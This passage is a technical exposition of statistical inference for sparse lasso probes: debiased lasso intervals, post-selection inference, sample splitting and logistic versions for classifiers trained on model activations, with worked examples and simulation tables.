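For the candidates with a correlation of 0.6, $\hat\Omega_{11}$ is 0.65/0.70² = 1.33. With 2,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error is 0.0258. Least squares would give 1/0.64 = 1.56 and a standard error of 0.0280. The nodewise penalty reduces the variance a little but adds a little bias, and the interval accounts only for the variance.

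### Projections and a convex program

Zhang and Zhang reached the same estimator by thinking about projections. Let $Z_j = X_j - X_{-j}\hat\gamma_j$ be the part of candidate $j$ that the nodewise regression fails to predict. Rearranging the formula for the corrected weight gives

$$\hat b_j = \frac{Z_j^\top\big(y - \sum_{k\neq j}X_k\hat\beta_k\big)}{Z_j^\top X_j} .$$

The estimator subtracts the lasso's estimate of what every other candidate contributes to the target, then fits the remainder using only the part of candidate $j$ that the other candidates don't predict. This is a sample version of the earlier formula for a population weight.

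In ordinary least squares, $Z_j$ is exactly uncorrelated with the other candidates, so subtracting their contributions first doesn't change the estimate. When there are more candidates than examples, the other candidates can usually reproduce candidate $j$ perfectly in the sample, which makes $Z_j$ zero. The nodewise penalty keeps $Z_j$ from being zero by letting it stay slightly correlated with the others. Subtracting their contributions then removes most of what those correlations would otherwise add to the estimate.

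Javanmard and Montanari kept the same correction but chose the approximate inverse differently. Smith (2026), in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, sets out their method, which finds row $j$ by solving a convex optimisation problem:

$$\text{minimise } m^\top\hat\Sigma m \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\hat\Sigma m - e_j\rVert_\infty \le \mu .$$

Here $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. The minimised quantity, $\hat\Omega_{jj}$, determines the width of the interval. The constraint limits every leak to $\mu$, which the researcher sets in advance. With nodewise regression, the limit depends on $\hat\tau_j^2$ and is known only after the regression is done.

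In the two-candidate example, a cap of 0.143 allows the same leak as nodewise regression did. The program's solution gives an $\hat\Omega_{11}$ of 0.95, compared with 1.33 for nodewise regression, so the interval is about 15% narrower. But the cap also applies to position $j$ itself, and the solution leaves 14.3% of the first weight's own shrinkage in place, the most the cap allows. This adds to the leak from the second weight, so a narrower interval from this program is not necessarily better.

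*Fast Debiasing of the LASSO Estimator* (Banerjee, Saunderson and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the same effect. When the candidates are nearly uncorrelated, the program's exact solution is the simple correction for uncorrelated candidates multiplied by $1-\mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the lasso weights of 0.15 and 0 become 0.24 and 0.072, slightly below the 0.25 and 0.08 that the full correction gives. At $\mu = 1$ there is no correction. The formula saves a great deal of computing but needs a cap $\mu$ of at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest correlation in the sample (for candidates with equal variances). For a correlation of 0.6 this minimum is 0.375, which would leave more than a third of the shrinkage in place.

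### When the remainder is small

Van de Geer and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 bounds the remainder for a fixed table of candidate values. It assumes a linear model with independent normal errors of equal variance, sample variances of at most $M^2$, and the compatibility condition. Let $S$ be the set of candidates with non-zero weights and $s_0$ the number of them. The condition requires a constant $\phi_0^2 > 0$ such that

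$$\lVert v_S\rVert_1^2 \le \frac{s_0\, v^\top\hat\Sigma v}{\phi_0^2} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert v_{S^c}\rVert_1 \le 3\lVert v_S\rVert_1 .$$

The vector $v$ is a possible error in the weights, with $v_S$ the part on the relevant candidates and $v_{S^c}$ the part on the rest. The quantity $v^\top\hat\Sigma v$ is the average squared change in the predictions that this error would cause. When there are more candidates than examples, some errors cause no change, so the data cannot rule them out. The compatibility condition requires that no such error be concentrated on the relevant candidates. It fails, for instance, if a relevant candidate has an exact duplicate.

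The compatibility condition is weaker than the irrepresentable condition, which the lasso needs to select the right set. The earlier example of the three political latents fails the irrepresentable condition but satisfies the compatibility condition with $\phi_0^2 = 0.28$. The lasso can select the wrong set and still estimate all the weights well enough for the correction to work.

Theorem 2.1 also requires a lasso penalty of at least $2M\sigma\sqrt{2(t^2+\log p)/n}$, where $t$ is any positive number. Then, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t^2}$, every entry of the remainder is smaller than

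$$8\sqrt n\,\Big(\max_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\hat\tau_j^2}\Big)\,\frac{\lambda s_0}{\phi_0^2} .$$

The proof multiplies two bounds. The leak is at most $\lambda_j/\hat\tau_j^2$, and the total absolute error of the lasso weights is at most $8\lambda s_0/\phi_0^2$. The penalties $\lambda$ and $\lambda_j$ are both of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, so the remainder multiplied by $\sqrt n$ is of order $s_0\log p/\sqrt n$, which shrinks as the sample grows.

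The bound shows how fast the remainder shrinks but is far too loose to estimate its size in a given sample. With 2,000 examples, 1,000 candidates, five non-zero weights, a leak of 0.1 and the favourable values $\phi_0 = M = \sigma = 1$, the bound guarantees only that the remainder is below about 37 with 95% probability, while the noise term has a standard deviation of about 1.

Theorem 2.2 turns this into a large-sample result for randomly drawn examples. It covers the case in which $p$ exceeds $n$ and both grow, with $\log p/n$ going to zero, and it has these assumptions:

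- The target is a linear function of the candidates plus independent normal noise of bounded variance.
- The examples are independent draws from a single multivariate normal distribution.
- The candidates have bounded variances, and the smallest eigenvalue of their population covariance matrix $\Sigma$ stays above some positive constant, so no combination of candidates comes close to being redundant.
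- The number of non-zero weights, $s_0$, is small relative to $\sqrt n/\log p$.
- Each row of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is sparse, meaning that its number of non-zero entries is small relative to $n/\log p$.
- Both kinds of penalty are suitable multiples of $\sqrt{\log p/n}$.

Under these assumptions, the compatibility condition holds with probability approaching 1, the largest entry of $\Delta$ goes to zero, and $\hat\Omega$ approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$. The intervals then have the right coverage in the limit.

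The first sparsity assumption concerns the true weights, so a short list of lasso weights does not confirm it. With a high enough penalty, the lasso produces a short list even if thousands of true weights are small but nonzero. The assumption is also stricter than the one needed to estimate the weights accurately. For the total error of the lasso weights to go to zero, $s_0$ usually has to be small relative to $\sqrt{n/\log p}$, which is larger than $\sqrt n/\log p$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log p}$.

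The sparse-row assumption allows candidate $j$ to correlate with thousands of others, as long as only a few of them help to predict it once the rest are known. Javanmard and Montanari's program does not need this assumption, since it does not rely on an accurate estimate of the inverse covariance matrix. Their theory instead requires the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ to stay bounded. This excludes, for example, a growing set of candidates that all share the same positive correlation.

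In another theorem, van de Geer and colleagues allow candidates and errors that are not normally distributed, provided that extreme values are rare enough. The noise term is then only approximately normal, and each row of $\Sigma^{-1}$ has to be sparser, with few non-zero entries relative to $\sqrt{n/\log p}$. They also extend the method to logistic regression, which needs further conditions.

### Honest and efficient intervals

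The de-sparsified lasso also avoids the non-uniform convergence that undermined earlier approximations for weights close to zero. Van de Geer and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions of Theorem 2.2,

$$\sup_{\beta}\ \left|P_\beta\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n(\hat b_j-\beta_j)}{\sigma\sqrt{\hat\Omega_{jj}}}\le z\right)-\Phi(z)\right| \longrightarrow 0 ,$$

where the supremum covers all weight vectors with at most $s_0$ non-zero entries. For a large enough sample, the normal approximation is therefore accurate for all such vectors at once, including those with weights a single standard error from zero. Statisticians call intervals with this property honest. It holds here because the distribution of the noise term does not depend on the true weights, and the bound on the remainder is the same for all of them.

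The intervals are also as narrow as they can be in the limit. The variance of $\hat b_j$ approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau_j^2},$$

where $\tau_j^2$ is the partial variance of candidate $j$. In the terms of semiparametric theory, which studies one parameter of interest among many unknown others, this is the smallest variance that any regular estimator can achieve. ("Regular" excludes estimators that do unusually well at a few special values, such as zero, and badly near them.) It is also the large-sample variance of least squares when the number of candidates is fixed. In contrast, a ridge-based correction that Bühlmann published in 2013 can only detect weights that are larger than order $1/\sqrt n$, so van de Geer and colleagues call it inefficient.

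### Coverage in simulations

Van de Geer and colleagues tested their intervals with 100 examples and 500 normally distributed candidates. In one design, candidates $j$ and $k$ have a correlation of $0.9^{|j-k|}$. In the other, every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Either 3 or 15 candidates have non-zero weights, and they are either first in the list or in random positions. The researchers drew these weights uniformly between 0 and either 2 or 4, used noise with standard deviation 1, and repeated each case with 100 draws of the noise.

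The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals for a maximum weight of 2. The bootstrap is a residual bootstrap that Chatterjee and Lahiri published in 2013.

| Candidates with non-zero weights | Correlation | De-sparsified lasso, non-zero weights | Bootstrap, non-zero weights | De-sparsified lasso, zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | Chain | 86% | 66% | 95% |
| First 3 | Equal | 90% | 45% | 95% |
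| Random 3 | Chain | 95% | 58% | 95% |
| Random 3 | Equal | 89% | 31% | 95% |
| First 15 | Chain | 76% | 79% | 96% |
| First 15 | Equal | 56% | 54% | 93% |
| Random 15 | Chain | 93% | 45% | 95% |
| Random 15 | Equal | 55% | 48% | 93% |

With three non-zero weights, the de-sparsified lasso is clearly better than the bootstrap, although its coverage falls to 86% in one case. The bootstrap covers nearly all the zero weights, but its intervals often have an average length close to zero. These intervals are not honest, because the bootstrap also produces similar ones around non-zero weights that it wrongly estimates as zero.

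With 15 non-zero weights and equal correlations, coverage is only slightly above 50%. Van de Geer and colleagues attribute this to insufficient sparsity. The quantity $\sqrt n/\log p$ is only 1.6 in these simulations, so even three non-zero weights do not count as sparse under the theorem. The equal-correlation design also breaks the row-sparsity assumption, since all 499 other candidates help slightly to predict each one, whereas in the chain only a candidate's immediate neighbours do.

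Position in the chain probably matters because adjacent relevant candidates are strongly correlated, so the lasso's error in one weight leaks into the next. When relevant candidates are in random positions, they are usually far apart, and coverage is close to 95%. The interval lengths are consistent with this explanation. An efficient interval for most candidates in the chain would be about 1.2 long, but the intervals for the first three candidates averaged 0.79. At this sample size, the nodewise penalty reduced the variance well below its large-sample value but introduced a bias that the intervals do not account for.

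Good coverage can also come from wide intervals. For 15 randomly placed weights in the chain, the intervals covered the truth but were too wide to be informative. Their average length was 2.4, and it rose to 4.4 when the maximum weight doubled. The true noise was the same in both cases, so the noise estimate had probably absorbed some of the signal that the lasso missed.

Smith's 2026 replication of Javanmard and Montanari's simulations had more favourable results, in a much easier setting. It used 1,000 examples and only 600 candidates, each correlated at 0.1 with its ten nearest neighbours and uncorrelated with the rest. In each case, either ten or 30 candidates had non-zero weights, all set to the same value of 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. Nominal 95% intervals covered the non-zero weights between 94.5% and 98.5% of the time, compared with 90% to 100% in the original study. Smith used only 20 draws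 of the noise for each case, so differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance.

The replicated intervals were 0.15 to 0.16 long on average, compared with 0.18 to 0.21 for the originals. The difference may be because Smith used the software's default settings, while Javanmard and Montanari had tuned theirs. Because there were more examples than candidates, ordinary least squares could also have been used, and its intervals would have been about 0.20 long. The replication therefore shows that the method works when the problem is easy, but gives little evidence about cases with more candidates than examples.

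Smith also ran the nodewise version and reported its error rates but not its coverage. When the non-zero weights were 0.1, it detected 82% to 86% of them, compared with 70% to 77% for Javanmard and Montanari's method. Both methods had false positive rates close to the intended 5%.

The order reversed on real data from 71 samples of bacteria with 4,088 gene-expression measurements each, where Javanmard and Montanari's intervals were the narrowest. Smith concludes that their method handles complex correlations better. But nobody knows the true weights for these genes, so we can't check whether the narrow intervals contain them. As in the two-candidate example, the convex program can produce narrow intervals by removing less of the bias.

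### Intervals that exclude the lasso estimate

Harris and Breheny raised a different objection in 2025. They fitted the lasso to gene-expression data from the eyes of 120 rats, using 18,975 genes to predict the activity of one other gene. Of the de-sparsified intervals, one for each predictor gene, 981 did not contain the lasso's estimate of the weight. They find such results hard to interpret. They argue that a researcher who chooses the lasso accepts shrinkage as reasonable and should want intervals that reflect it.

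Their alternative gives up the requirement that each weight has the stated coverage, and asks only that the average over all the weights is right:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}P(\text{interval } j \text{ contains } \beta_j) = 1-\alpha ,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the stated coverage, such as 95%. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the lasso penalty corresponds to a prior belief that most weights are close to zero. Harris and Breheny's method, the Relaxed Lasso Posterior, combines this prior with the data for each weight, treating the lasso's selection of the other candidates as given. On the rat data, only 71 of its intervals excluded the lasso estimate, and it took 1.2 seconds.

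When most weights are zero, average coverage can be high even if coverage of the non-zero weights is poor. In one of Harris and Breheny's simulations, ten of the 101 weights were non-zero and the intervals had a nominal coverage of 80%. Their method's average coverage was above 80%, because it covered the zero weights 96% of the time, but it covered the smallest non-zero weights only 49% of the time and the largest 33%. The same can happen with the de-sparsified lasso. In the equal-correlation design with the first 15 weights non-zero, its average coverage was about 92% across all 500 candidates but only 56% for the non-zero weights. But in Harris and Breheny's comparison, which used uncorrelated candidates, the de-sparsified lasso's coverage stayed close to the nominal 80% for weights of every size.

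An interval can be correct without containing the lasso estimate. With 2,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the lasso weight of 0.15 in the uncorrelated example has a corrected value of 0.25 and an interval from about 0.21 to 0.29. The interval excludes 0.15 because the penalty shrank the weight by more than four standard errors.

Harris and Breheny do not claim that either definition of coverage is superior. Average coverage suits someone who wants to summarize thousands of weights and is willing to assume in advance that large ones are unlikely. A claim about one particular latent's population weight needs coverage for that weight. Someone who reports a population weight should therefore give the corrected estimate with its interval, and present the lasso weight separately as a description of the probe.

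## Intervals for weights that were selected first, 2013 onwards

The de-sparsified lasso gives every candidate an interval, whether or not the lasso kept it. Its 95% coverage applies to a candidate the researcher named before looking at the data. A researcher with 16,384 latents will usually report only the few that look important, and coverage among those can be far below 95%.

Suppose 20 of the latents have large non-zero weights and the rest are null. The researcher computes all the 95% intervals and reports the ones that exclude zero. About 818 null latents (5% of them) will have such an interval by chance, and all of these intervals are wrong. Including the 20 real signals, the researcher reports about 838 intervals, of which only about 19, or 2%, contain their population weights.

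Choosing the largest estimate, as in the earlier example with 1,000 null candidates, does less harm when the signal is strong. In a simulation in Neufeld, Perry and Witten's *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the field, ordinary 90% intervals for the largest of a set of independent estimates covered the target less than 1% of the time when there was no signal. With a strong signal, coverage was 89%, because the same candidate then has the largest estimate in nearly every sample and chance has little influence on the choice.

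### Covering all the weights at once

One remedy is to make the intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all 16,384 contain their targets. Any subset of them is then safe to report, however the researcher chose it. The Bonferroni correction achieves this by dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the candidates. The multiplier on the standard error becomes

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{0.05}{2\times 16{,}384}\right)\approx 4.67$$

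instead of 1.96, which makes each interval 2.4 times as wide. Bonferroni simply adds up the error probabilities, so it needs no assumption about how the estimates depend on each other. It does need the normal approximation to hold very far from the centre, where the probability of a miss is about three in a million.

When the estimates are correlated, several intervals tend to miss together and Bonferroni is wider than necessary. Zhang and Cheng (2016), in *Simultaneous Inference for High-dimensional Linear Models*, use a bootstrap to take this into account. For any group $G$ of candidates, they draw a standard normal number $e_i$ for each example and compute

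$$T^* = \max_{j\in G}\ \frac{\big|\sum_{i=1}^n \hat\Theta_j^\top x_i\, e_i\big|}{\sqrt{n\,\hat\Omega_{jj}}} ,$$

where $\hat\Theta_j$ is row $j$ of the approximate inverse, written as a column, and $x_i$ holds the candidate values for example $i$. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of $T^*$ replaces 1.96 for every candidate in the group. The procedure never refits the lasso. It simulates only the noise term of the corrected weights, which is normal, so it avoids the problem that defeats the ordinary bootstrap.

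In the running example, the errors in the two corrected weights have a correlation of about −0.95. The bootstrap multiplier is about 2.07, compared with 2.24 for Bonferroni. The difference is usually smaller with thousands of candidates. For 16,384 independent estimates, the exact multiplier is 4.66, almost the same as Bonferroni's. Even if the latents came in 8,192 pairs whose errors always had the same size, the multiplier would fall only to about 4.52.

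The bootstrap also needs somewhat stronger assumptions than a single interval does. Both $s_0^2(\log p)^3/n$ and $(\log pn)^7/n$ must approach zero, where $s_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. With 16,384 candidates and 1,024 examples, the second quantity is about 344,000, so Zhang and Cheng's theorem gives little direct support for using the bootstrap at the sample sizes common in probing.

### The false coverage rate

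Simultaneous coverage is a strict standard, since a single miss among thousands of intervals counts as a failure. In 2005, Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed controlling the false coverage rate instead. This is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their targets, counted as zero if the researcher reports none. Their adjustment gives each of $R$ selected candidates an interval with coverage

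$$1-\frac{0.05\,R}{p}.$$

With nine weights selected from 16,384 candidates, the multiplier is about 4.19. If the researcher reported all of the candidates, the multiplier would be 1.96, because there would be no selection to correct for.

This level is valid for independent estimates if the number selected does not depend on the exact value of any one selected estimate. Otherwise, the smallest number that could have been selected as that value varied replaces $R$. Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved a version for certain kinds of positive dependence, with further restrictions on the selection rule. The running example shows that estimates for correlated latents are not independent, and the conditions for that version are hard to verify for thousands of latents.

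For arbitrary dependence, the permitted error has to be divided by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1p$, which is about 10.3 here. The multiplier for nine selected latents then rises to 4.69, slightly above Bonferroni's. The adjustment gives narrower intervals than Bonferroni only if the researcher selects at least eleven. So for a short list from a large set of correlated latents, Bonferroni is both simpler and no worse. (A method called knockoffs controls false positives in the list itself, but gives no intervals.)

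All these adjustments average over the selections that could have occurred. Neufeld and colleagues show why this may be unsatisfactory. They simulated one candidate with a true value of 4 and others with true values of zero, all estimated with a standard error of 1. They then used Bonferroni to construct a 90% interval for the true value of the candidate with the largest estimate. Overall coverage was 98%, but it was only 81% when the selection was wrong, meaning that a candidate with a true value of zero had the largest estimate.

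### Population weights and submodel weights

Another approach is to construct intervals with correct coverage conditional on the selection that occurred. The intervals are usually for different weights. After selecting nine latents, a researcher may want their weights in the best predictor that uses only those nine. These submodel weights generally differ from the population weights, which come from the best predictor that uses all 16,384.

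Write $M$ for the selected set, $R$ for the remaining candidates and $\Sigma$ for the population covariance matrix. The submodel weights are

$$\beta^M = \beta_M + \Sigma_{MM}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{MR}\,\beta_R .$$

The second term is the amount that the omitted candidates add to the selected candidates' weights. In the running example, latent 2 has a population weight of 0, but in a submodel containing only latent 2 its weight is $0 + 0.95\times 0.1 = 0.095$.

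With 2,000 fresh examples, the standard error of that weight is about 0.022, and a 95% interval for it would exclude zero in about 99% of samples. Excluding zero is correct, because the target is 0.095. But an interval for the population weight of latent 2 should contain zero. The two results are consistent because latent 2 helps a probe only when the probe lacks latent 1.

Reading the first interval as an answer to the second question would be a mistake, and an easy one to make because the lasso sometimes selects latent 2 before latent 1. The two targets agree if the selected set contains every candidate with a non-zero population weight, or if any such candidates it omits are uncorrelated with the selected ones. Neither condition is easy to check in a large dictionary of latents.

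In *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) chose the submodel weight as their target because intervals for it do not require the true relation to be linear or sparse.

### Conditioning on what the lasso selected

Lee and colleagues hold the candidate values fixed and assume that the targets have independent normal noise with a known variance $\sigma^2$. They then ask which vectors of targets $y$ would have led the lasso to select the same candidates with the same signs. In the notation used earlier, with $s$ for the signs and $X_M$ for the selected columns, the selected weights are

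$$\hat\beta_M = (X_M^\top X_M)^{-1}(X_M^\top y - n\lambda s),$$

and the selection stays the same as long as two conditions hold:

- Each entry of $\hat\beta_M$ has the sign given in $s$.
- Every dropped candidate $k$ satisfies $\big|X_k^\top(y-X_M\hat\beta_M)\big|/n < \lambda$.

Once $M$ and $s$ are fixed, $\hat\beta_M$ is a linear function of $y$ plus a constant, so both conditions are linear inequalities in $y$. The target vectors that satisfy these inequalities form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, so the technique is called the polyhedral method.

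The estimate of interest is the least-squares weight of candidate $j$ after refitting with only the selected candidates. It equals $\eta^\top y$ for a vector $\eta$ that depends on $X_M$. Lee and colleagues split $y$ into this estimate and a part that is independent of it, and hold the independent part at its observed value. Only the estimate can then vary, and as it does, $y$ moves along a line through the polyhedron. $y$ stays inside the polyhedron while the estimate is between two limits, $V^-$ and $V^+$, either of which may be infinite.

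Given the selection, the refitted weight therefore follows a normal distribution with everything outside the range from $V^-$ to $V^+$ cut off. If its target is $\theta$ and its ordinary standard error is $\tau$, the probability of a value no larger than $x$ is

$$F_\theta(x)=\frac{\Phi\big(\frac{x-\theta}{\tau}\big)-\Phi\big(\frac{V^- -\theta}{\tau}\big)}{\Phi\big(\frac{V^+-\theta}{\tau}\big)-\Phi\big(\frac{V^- -\theta}{\tau}\big)} .$$

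The 95% interval contains every $\theta$ for which $F_\theta$, at the observed weight, lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Its coverage is exact at any sample size if the assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues proved that conditional coverage for each selected weight also keeps the false coverage rate at or below 5%. This holds regardless of how the estimates depend on each other.

With a single standardised candidate and a penalty of two standard errors, the lasso selects the candidate with a positive sign when its least-squares weight exceeds two standard errors. If the observed weight is four standard errors, the ordinary interval runs from 2.0 to 6.0 standard errors and the conditional interval from 1.6 to 6.0. The correction is small because the observed weight is well above the selection threshold.

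In an example with diabetes patients' data, the lasso selected four variables. The conditional intervals for the strong effects were almost the same as the ordinary ones, but one variable that had looked significant no longer did. Lee and colleagues compared these intervals with those from PoSI, a method Richard Berk and others published in 2013. PoSI's intervals cover the weights of all possible submodels at once, and they were 1.36 times as wide as the ordinary ones. With 16,384 candidates, the number of possible submodel weights has nearly 5,000 digits.

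Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*, extended the polyhedral method from the lasso at one penalty to tests at any step as the lasso penalty falls, and to stepwise selection. They also released an R package for it called selectiveInference.

### Very long intervals

Now suppose the observed weight in the one-candidate example is 2.1 standard errors, just above the cutoff of 2. The ordinary interval runs from 0.1 to 4.1, while the conditional interval runs from −34.8 to 3.1. The conditional interval extends so far below zero because, if the true weight were very negative, the rare samples that passed the cutoff would nearly all pass it narrowly. An observation just above the cutoff therefore cannot rule out a very negative weight.

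Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that the expected length of these intervals is always infinite. As the observed weight approaches a cutoff, the interval's length grows roughly in proportion to one divided by the distance between them. The probability density of the observed weight does not fall to zero at the cutoff, so the average length diverges. Most intervals can still be short, but the worst are extremely long, and the 99.9th percentile of length is roughly ten times the 99th.

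Part of the problem comes from conditioning on the signs as well as on the selected set. If we condition only on the lasso having selected the candidate, the interval in the example runs from −0.7 to 3.1. A very negative true weight would have led the lasso to select the candidate with a negative sign, so a positive observation is now evidence against such a weight. This takes more computing, because there are $2^{|M|}$ possible sign patterns, or 512 for nine candidates.

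It does not always make the interval's expected length finite either. Kivaranovic and Leeb showed that this length is finite when the lasso selects just one candidate, but in their simulations with 100 examples it was typically infinite unless the lasso selected almost none or almost all of the candidates. Whether it is infinite depends on the candidate values and the selected set, not on the true weights.

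Adding randomness to the selection step helps more. The researcher can add noise to the targets before running the lasso, or run it on only part of the data. The inference then uses all the original data, conditional on the selection. The second version is called data carving. *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2020) proves that both versions give intervals of bounded length when combined with the polyhedral method.

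Neufeld and colleagues compared several of these methods on a related problem, estimating the average outcome within groups that a regression tree found. All the selective methods reached the intended 90% coverage. Using all the data for selection found the groups most accurately but sometimes gave extremely long intervals. At the same selection accuracy, the randomised method gave shorter intervals than sample splitting.

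### Sample splitting

Sample splitting is much simpler. The researcher selects candidates on one part of the data, then fits an ordinary regression on the other part using only those candidates. The second part had no influence on the selection, so the usual intervals have the right coverage for the submodel weights. The researcher can select candidates in any way, including with a filter on class averages, a cross-validated penalty or an informal look at the top latents. The polyhedral method requires a mathematical description of every step that used the labels.

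Splitting the data reduces power. With an even split, the intervals are about $\sqrt2$ times as wide. If a weight is three full-sample standard errors from zero, an ordinary 95% interval excludes zero in 85% of samples, but an interval from half the data does so in only 56%. Selection is also less reliable with fewer examples, so a candidate weight may not reach the second stage.

The table compares half-widths for nine selected latents out of 16,384, in units of the full-sample standard error.

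| Method | Target | What the 95% describes | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Population weight | One latent named in advance | 1.96 |
| False coverage rate, independent estimates | Population weight | Expected share of reported intervals that are right | 4.19 |
| Bonferroni | Population weight | All 16,384 intervals at once | 4.67 |
| False coverage rate, any dependence | Population weight | Expected share of reported intervals that are right | 4.69 |
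| Even split | Submodel weight | Each selected latent | 2.77 |
| Even split with Bonferroni | Submodel weight | All nine intervals at once | 3.92 |

The standard error also depends on the target. It is often smaller in a submodel, which contains fewer correlated candidates, so the difference in width may be greater than the table shows.

The results also depend on which examples fall into which half. In the running example, either latent can enter the lasso first, as with the half-samples in stability selection. Two researchers with the same data but different random splits could therefore report different latents, with valid intervals for different targets. Methods that add noise before selection share this drawback.

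Combining p-values from many splits makes the result more stable. Van de Geer and colleagues list this among the earlier approaches to uncertainty in sparse models. When different splits select different submodels, there is no single submodel weight to test. The combined p-values are therefore for tests of the population weight, and their validity depends on whether the selection step kept all the relevant candidates.

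Zhang and Cheng also use a split to study population weights. They first discard the candidates that correlate weakly with the target in one part of the data, then apply the de-sparsified lasso and their bootstrap to the rest of the data. With 1,024 examples split evenly, one of their rules would keep 82 candidates. Bonferroni's multiplier for 82 candidates is about 3.43, but the smaller sample brings the half-width to 4.85 full-sample standard errors, slightly more than the 4.67 for all 16,384 candidates without a split. At this size, the main gain may be shorter computing time. The first step also has to keep every relevant candidate, and it can miss one that matters only in combination with others.

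### Tuned penalties and yes-or-no labels

Most sparse probes fall outside Lee and colleagues' setting because they use a cross-validated penalty and yes-or-no labels. The exact theory requires a penalty chosen without looking at the targets. If the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, the selection event must also include that choice.

Earlier methods accounted for cross-validation exactly only when it compared squared errors, and approximately by adding randomness. In *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) extended the exact approach to cross-validation by $R^2$, the share of variance explained. Their software runs the selection algorithm and records the range of data over which each comparison has the same outcome. For three-fold cross-validation, the resulting conditions are polynomial inequalities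 of degree twelve, compared with degree one at a fixed penalty. The p-values are exact if the targets are normally distributed with a known covariance matrix.

Yes-or-no labels cannot satisfy that assumption. The review by Neufeld and colleagues describes randomised methods for penalised logistic regression and a technique called data fission. For binary labels, fission can flip each label at random with a known probability $\epsilon$. The researcher selects candidates using the noisy labels, then analyses the original labels given the noisy ones. If the logistic model is correct, the second step is simple, because each noisy label shifts the log-odds of the original by $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, up if the noisy label is yes and down if it is no. If the submodel is only an approximation, the second regression may estimate something other than the original submodel weights. Neufeld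 and colleagues warn that inference after fission can be surprisingly difficult and that standard software does not handle it.

For a logistic probe with a cross-validated penalty, sample splitting is therefore the easiest method to justify. The researcher does all the filtering and tuning on one part of the data, then fits an unpenalised logistic regression to the other part, using standard errors that remain valid if the model is only an approximation. The resulting intervals are for the submodel's weights, and the second part must contain enough examples for the normal approximation to be accurate.

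## Applying the theory to a classifier on activations, 2014 onwards

Intervals for a classifier's population weights require the de-sparsified lasso, but yes-or-no labels cannot be a linear function of the candidates plus normal noise, as its main theorem assumes. Independent, normally distributed examples and few non-zero weights are doubtful assumptions for activations too, although later work has replaced some of them with weaker ones. (Nearly redundant candidates are a large enough problem to need separate treatment.)

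### The logistic version

Van de Geer and colleagues extended their correction to logistic regression in 2014, and Janková and van de Geer (2016), in *Confidence regions for high-dimensional generalized linear models under sparsity*, proved it valid under somewhat different conditions. Write $\hat\pi_i$ for the probability that the lasso probe gives to a "yes" for example $i$. The optimality conditions keep their earlier form, with $y_i - \hat\pi_i$ as the residual:

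$$\frac{1}{n}X^\top(y - \hat\pi) = \lambda\hat\kappa .$$

Here $X$ includes a column of ones for the constant, which has no penalty, so its entry on the right is zero.

In linear regression, raising the weighted sum by 0.1 always raises the prediction by 0.1. In logistic regression, it raises the probability by about $0.1\,w_i$, where $w_i = \hat\pi_i(1-\hat\pi_i)$. This factor is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, but only 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Examples about which the probe is unsure therefore contain most of the information about the weights. The matrix to invert is no longer the covariance matrix of the candidates but the information matrix,

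$$\hat\Sigma_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,x_i x_i^\top ,$$

and nodewise regression uses the same factors:

$$\hat\gamma_j = \arg\min_\gamma\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(x_{ij} - x_{i,-j}^\top\gamma\big)^2 + 2\lambda_j\lVert\gamma\rVert_1 .$$

The approximate inverse $\hat\Theta$ follows from these regressions as before, with the factors $w_i$ also included in $\hat\tau_j^2$. The corrected weights and their standard errors are

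$$\hat b = \hat\beta + \hat\Theta\,\frac{1}{n}X^\top(y-\hat\pi), \qquad
\mathrm{SE}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\,\hat\Theta_j^\top\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\hat\pi_i)^2 x_i x_i^\top\Big]\hat\Theta_j}\ .$$

If the logistic model is correct, the squared residuals equal $w_i$ on average, so the matrix in square brackets estimates the same quantity as $\hat\Sigma_w$. A researcher who probes the same activations for several yes-or-no properties has to repeat the nodewise regressions for each property, because $w_i$ depends on the fitted probe.

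The logistic version also has a source of error that linear regression lacks. The correction assumes that the information doesn't change between the lasso weights and the true weights, but the information falls as the weights grow. Suppose a single candidate takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, the constant is zero and the penalty is 0.10. Even without sampling noise, a true weight of 0.5 gives a lasso weight of 0.09 and a corrected weight of 0.49, which is close enough. A true weight of 1.5 gives a lasso weight of 0.93 and a corrected weight of 1.43, and a true weight of 3 gives 1.75 and only 2.55. The shrunken probe's probabilities are too close to one half, so it overstates the information and the correction is too small.

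### Coverage with yes-or-no labels

Janková and van de Geer tested the method on 100 normally distributed candidates, three of which had a weight of 1. There were more examples than candidates, so they could compare it with ordinary maximum likelihood, which is logistic regression without a penalty. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Examples | Method | Non-zero weights | Zero weights |
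|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | De-sparsified lasso | 81.7% | 91.9% |
| 400 | Maximum likelihood | 32.0% | 89.1% |
| 800 | De-sparsified lasso | 87.2% | 93.2% |
| 800 | Maximum likelihood | 65.7% | 92.9% |

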